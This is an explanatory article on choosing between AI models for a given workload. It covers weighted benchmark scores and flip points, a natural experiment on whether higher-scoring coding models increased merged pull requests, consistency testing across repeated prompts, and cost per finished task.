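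In late 2026, OpenAI divides its models by task difficulty and price. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. OpenAI sells both in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and to developers. Specialised models still exist where controlling access matters more than ability, such as the restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, which 9to5Mac lists among the year's releases.

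Choosing a model was still complicated after the merger. Raschka counted 72 configurations by multiplying two products, three GPT-5.6 models, six effort levels and two speeds. Luna at extra-high effort may be both better and cheaper than Sol at medium, so buyers can tell little from a model's name alone.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Alibaba split its models by how they answer, while OpenAI merged its models by subject. Thinking at length and answering immediately are opposite responses to the same question, so training for one can directly undo training for the other. Good code and good prose answer different requests, so training for one need not weaken the other. OpenAI also still had separate Instant and Thinking models when it launched GPT-5.4, and expected them to develop at different speeds. This explanation fits both cases, but neither company published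 the controlled comparison that would confirm it.

### Finding the weight at which the choice flips

To find out which model suits the work, a buyer can start by listing the tasks, preferably from a month of real requests. The buyer can then weight each task by how much a better result is worth. Ten contracts may deserve more weight than a thousand routine emails.

Next, the buyer runs each candidate on examples of their own, with the prompts, tools, safeguards and effort level that the finished product will use. Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them.

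Suppose the test covers A, B and two more models, C and D. The last three columns give each model's weighted average when coding makes up 30%, 50% or 70% of the weight.

| Model | Coding | Writing | 30% coding | 50% coding | 70% coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 66.0 | 70.0 | **74.0** |
| B | 72 | 70 | **70.6** | **71.0** | 71.4 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 66.5 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| D | 76 | 63 | 66.9 | 69.5 | 72.1 |

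C can go at once, because B beats it on both tasks. The other three are on the Pareto frontier. If w is the weight on coding, A scores 80w + 60(1 − w) and B scores 72w + 70(1 − w). They are equal when 18w = 10, so A wins only if coding has more than about 56% of the weight. In general, the choice between two models flips at

w = writing gap / (writing gap + coding gap),

which here is 10 / (10 + 8).

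D never has the best weighted average of coding and writing scores. It comes closest when coding has 56% of the weight, where it averages 70.2 and A and B tie at 71.1. But strength in one task doesn't always make up for weakness in another, as averaging implies. A buyer who needs at least 75 on coding and at least 62 on writing has to choose D, because A scores too low on writing and B too low on coding.

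A single index doesn't show these differences. If it averages three coding benchmarks and one writing benchmark, coding gets 75% of the weight, and model A leads model B by 75.0 to 71.5. A buyer whose work is 30% coding and 70% writing would choose A based on the index, but with weights that match their work, A scores 66.0 and B scores 70.6. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has implicit weights, which depend on the benchmarks it includes and how sharply each separates strong models from weak ones.

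The flip point is only as precise as the scores. If each gap could be four points larger or smaller, the flip point could be anywhere from 33% coding (6 / 18) to 78% (14 / 18). Measuring the gaps that precisely takes about 460 examples per task if the two models get different results on a fifth of them. With 100 examples, the eight-point coding gap could be chance. A buyer whose work is 90% coding can still pick A with some confidence, but a buyer whose work is 50% coding should treat the models as equal and choose on price.

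### What a higher coding score bought in practice

It helps to test models on one's own work because a gap in benchmark scores may not appear there. The best evidence comes from the 19 days when customers lost access to Claude Fable 5. A US export control directive cut them all off on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

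Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the cut-off as a natural experiment. On GitHub, developers propose changes to a project as pull requests, and maintainers merge the ones they accept. Anthropic's programming tool can add the name of the model that helped write a request. Hua compared 297 developers whose requests named Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and whose requests never named Fable 5. Before Fable 5's release, the two groups were similar in how much they submitted and how often it was merged.

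The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts changes shared by both groups. If the merge rate of Fable 5 users fell by 3 points during the suspension while the other group's fell by 2, the loss of Fable 5 would account for 1 point. Hua fitted a model with a separate baseline for each developer and each day, and averaged the periods before and after the suspension. With access to Fable 5, the share of requests merged within seven days was 1.4 points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

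Developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything when they had it, so this understates its effect on the requests it helped write. Hua estimates that effect at +2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The same developers also kept opening requests at about the same rate, with 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

Hua then looked at 1,208 developers who chose to upgrade to a newer Claude model. In the week after, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), although the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Compared with developers who didn't switch, they merged 2.4% more requests a week (−4.9% to +10.2%).

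The merge rate had little room to rise because it was already 92.7% among Fable 5 users before the release. In a sample of 2,019 requests, 95% were merged by their own authors, so a merge mostly shows that a developer was satisfied and doesn't measure time saved or code quality. Some outcomes with more room to improve, such as merging within an hour, didn't change either. But the weekly count is compatible with a 10% gain, which many companies would gladly pay for, so Hua's title claims more than the data can establish.

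Another weakness is that only about 1% of merged requests from the tool name a model in their description. The first period with Fable 5 lasted just three days, and in the second only 27% of the group's requests named it, partly because subscribers could at first use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it. Developers may also have postponed hard jobs until the model returned, though the length of their descriptions and the share of new features showed no sign of this.

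Hua's explanation is that developers mostly hand over work the older model can already do. If so, a large coding gap on a benchmark can shrink to almost nothing on a buyer's own tasks. Suppose that on one company's code A scores 95 and B scores 94, while the writing scores stay at 60 and 70. B is then the better choice, even for a company that mostly writes software, unless coding gets more than 10/11 (91%) of the weight, compared with 56% on the benchmark scores.

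### Being right every time

Average scores also hide how often a model fails on a task it can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this, built by Google researchers, with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The prompts come in families of four, one original and three close variants.

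The researchers gave each prompt to a model six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five right answers, the single-try score is 83%, but the chance of four in a row is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying these chances over the four prompts of a family gives the probability that all 16 answers are right. A model that makes one mistake in the 24 runs of a family scores 96% for single tries and 33% for consistency.

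The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on consistency:

| Model | Single try | Always right | Mathematics and rule-following | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
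| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

The last two columns also show consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29 points behind when every answer has to be right. Astra's errors are unusually concentrated in a few prompts. If they had fallen at random, then with a 97.8% success rate Astra would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. A buyer can work around a few prompts that always fail, for example by sending them to a person, but can't do that with mistakes that turn up anywhere.

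The choice between Fable 5.2 and Hydrogen depends on how the buyer weights different tasks. Hydrogen scores 10 points higher on mathematics and rule-following, and Fable 5.2 scores 14.5 points higher on vision. If only these two kinds of task matter, Hydrogen is the better choice when mathematics and rule-following get more than about 59% of the weight, even though its overall score is lower. Each of these scores is uncertain by around 10 points either way, so the buyer would need to confirm the gaps on other examples.

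Price is a poor guide to consistency. Neon, a mid-tier Google model, scored higher than the company's flagship, Carbon, though the difference is within the margin of error. More reasoning effort helped mainly with text. Moving Carbon from low to high effort raised its score on mathematics and rule-following from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The extra tokens therefore bring little benefit to someone who mostly needs a model to read images.

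The absolute numbers don't carry over to everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that some model had already got wrong. Even people, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly. The test also excludes long jobs in which the model uses tools, where one mistake can ruin everything after it. A buyer can use the same method by running every example at least four times and counting how many the model gets right every time.

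### Price, speed and the next upgrade

A model's real cost includes its failures. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and a failure costs h to put right, the average cost of a finished task is c + (1 − p) · h. A dearer model pays for itself when

h > (difference in c) / (difference in p).

Suppose A costs $1.20 per coding task and B costs $0.40. A fails on eight fewer tasks per hundred, so it is worth the extra 80 cents only if a failure costs more than $10. A failure at a software company probably does cost more than that. Waiting time should be included in c if a person sits idle while the model works.

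Fable 5 cost exactly twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5* (3h4x, 2026). If using Fable 5 added a dollar to a typical pull request, Hua's estimated gain of 2.7 percentage points in merge rate would justify the extra dollar only where an unmerged request costs more than $37. At the upper end of the interval, 8 points, the threshold is $12.50. These thresholds leave out any time the stronger model saves, which Hua couldn't measure. Buyers became choosier after the price went up. "So we started to think about what work went where," the writer Drew Breunig recalled in an August post that Willison quoted.

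Token prices alone can mislead, because models and settings differ in how many tokens they use, so the cost of a finished task is a better basis for comparison. Drawing one pelican cost 2.4 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol at high effort and 13.7 cents at maximum effort, while Astra cost 11.6 cents at high effort and 88.7 cents at maximum. Sol at maximum effort therefore cost more than Astra at high effort, even though Astra's tokens are four times as expensive. On Work360, Alibaba cut the cost per task from $4.43 to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, partly through lower prices and partly because the model used fewer tokens.

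The choice between one model and several also goes out of date as providers release new versions. Hua counted eight upgrades in Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families between February and September 2026, about one a month. Customers may not get to decide whether to upgrade. For example, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent its traffic to Gemini 3.6 Flash while Kelly and colleagues were still preparing their test. A buyer who keeps a fixed set of examples can rerun it after each upgrade and compare the versions item by item, as in a test for a decline.

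Suppose B's next version gains 5 points in coding and loses 4 in writing, for scores of 77 and 66. The share of coding work above which A has the higher average then rises from 56% to 67%. A buyer who uses A and whose work is 60% coding would do better to switch to the new B, which averages 72.6 against A's 72.0. A buyer whose work is 30% coding would do better to stay with the old B for as long as the company sells it, because upgrading would lower their average from 70.6 to 69.3.
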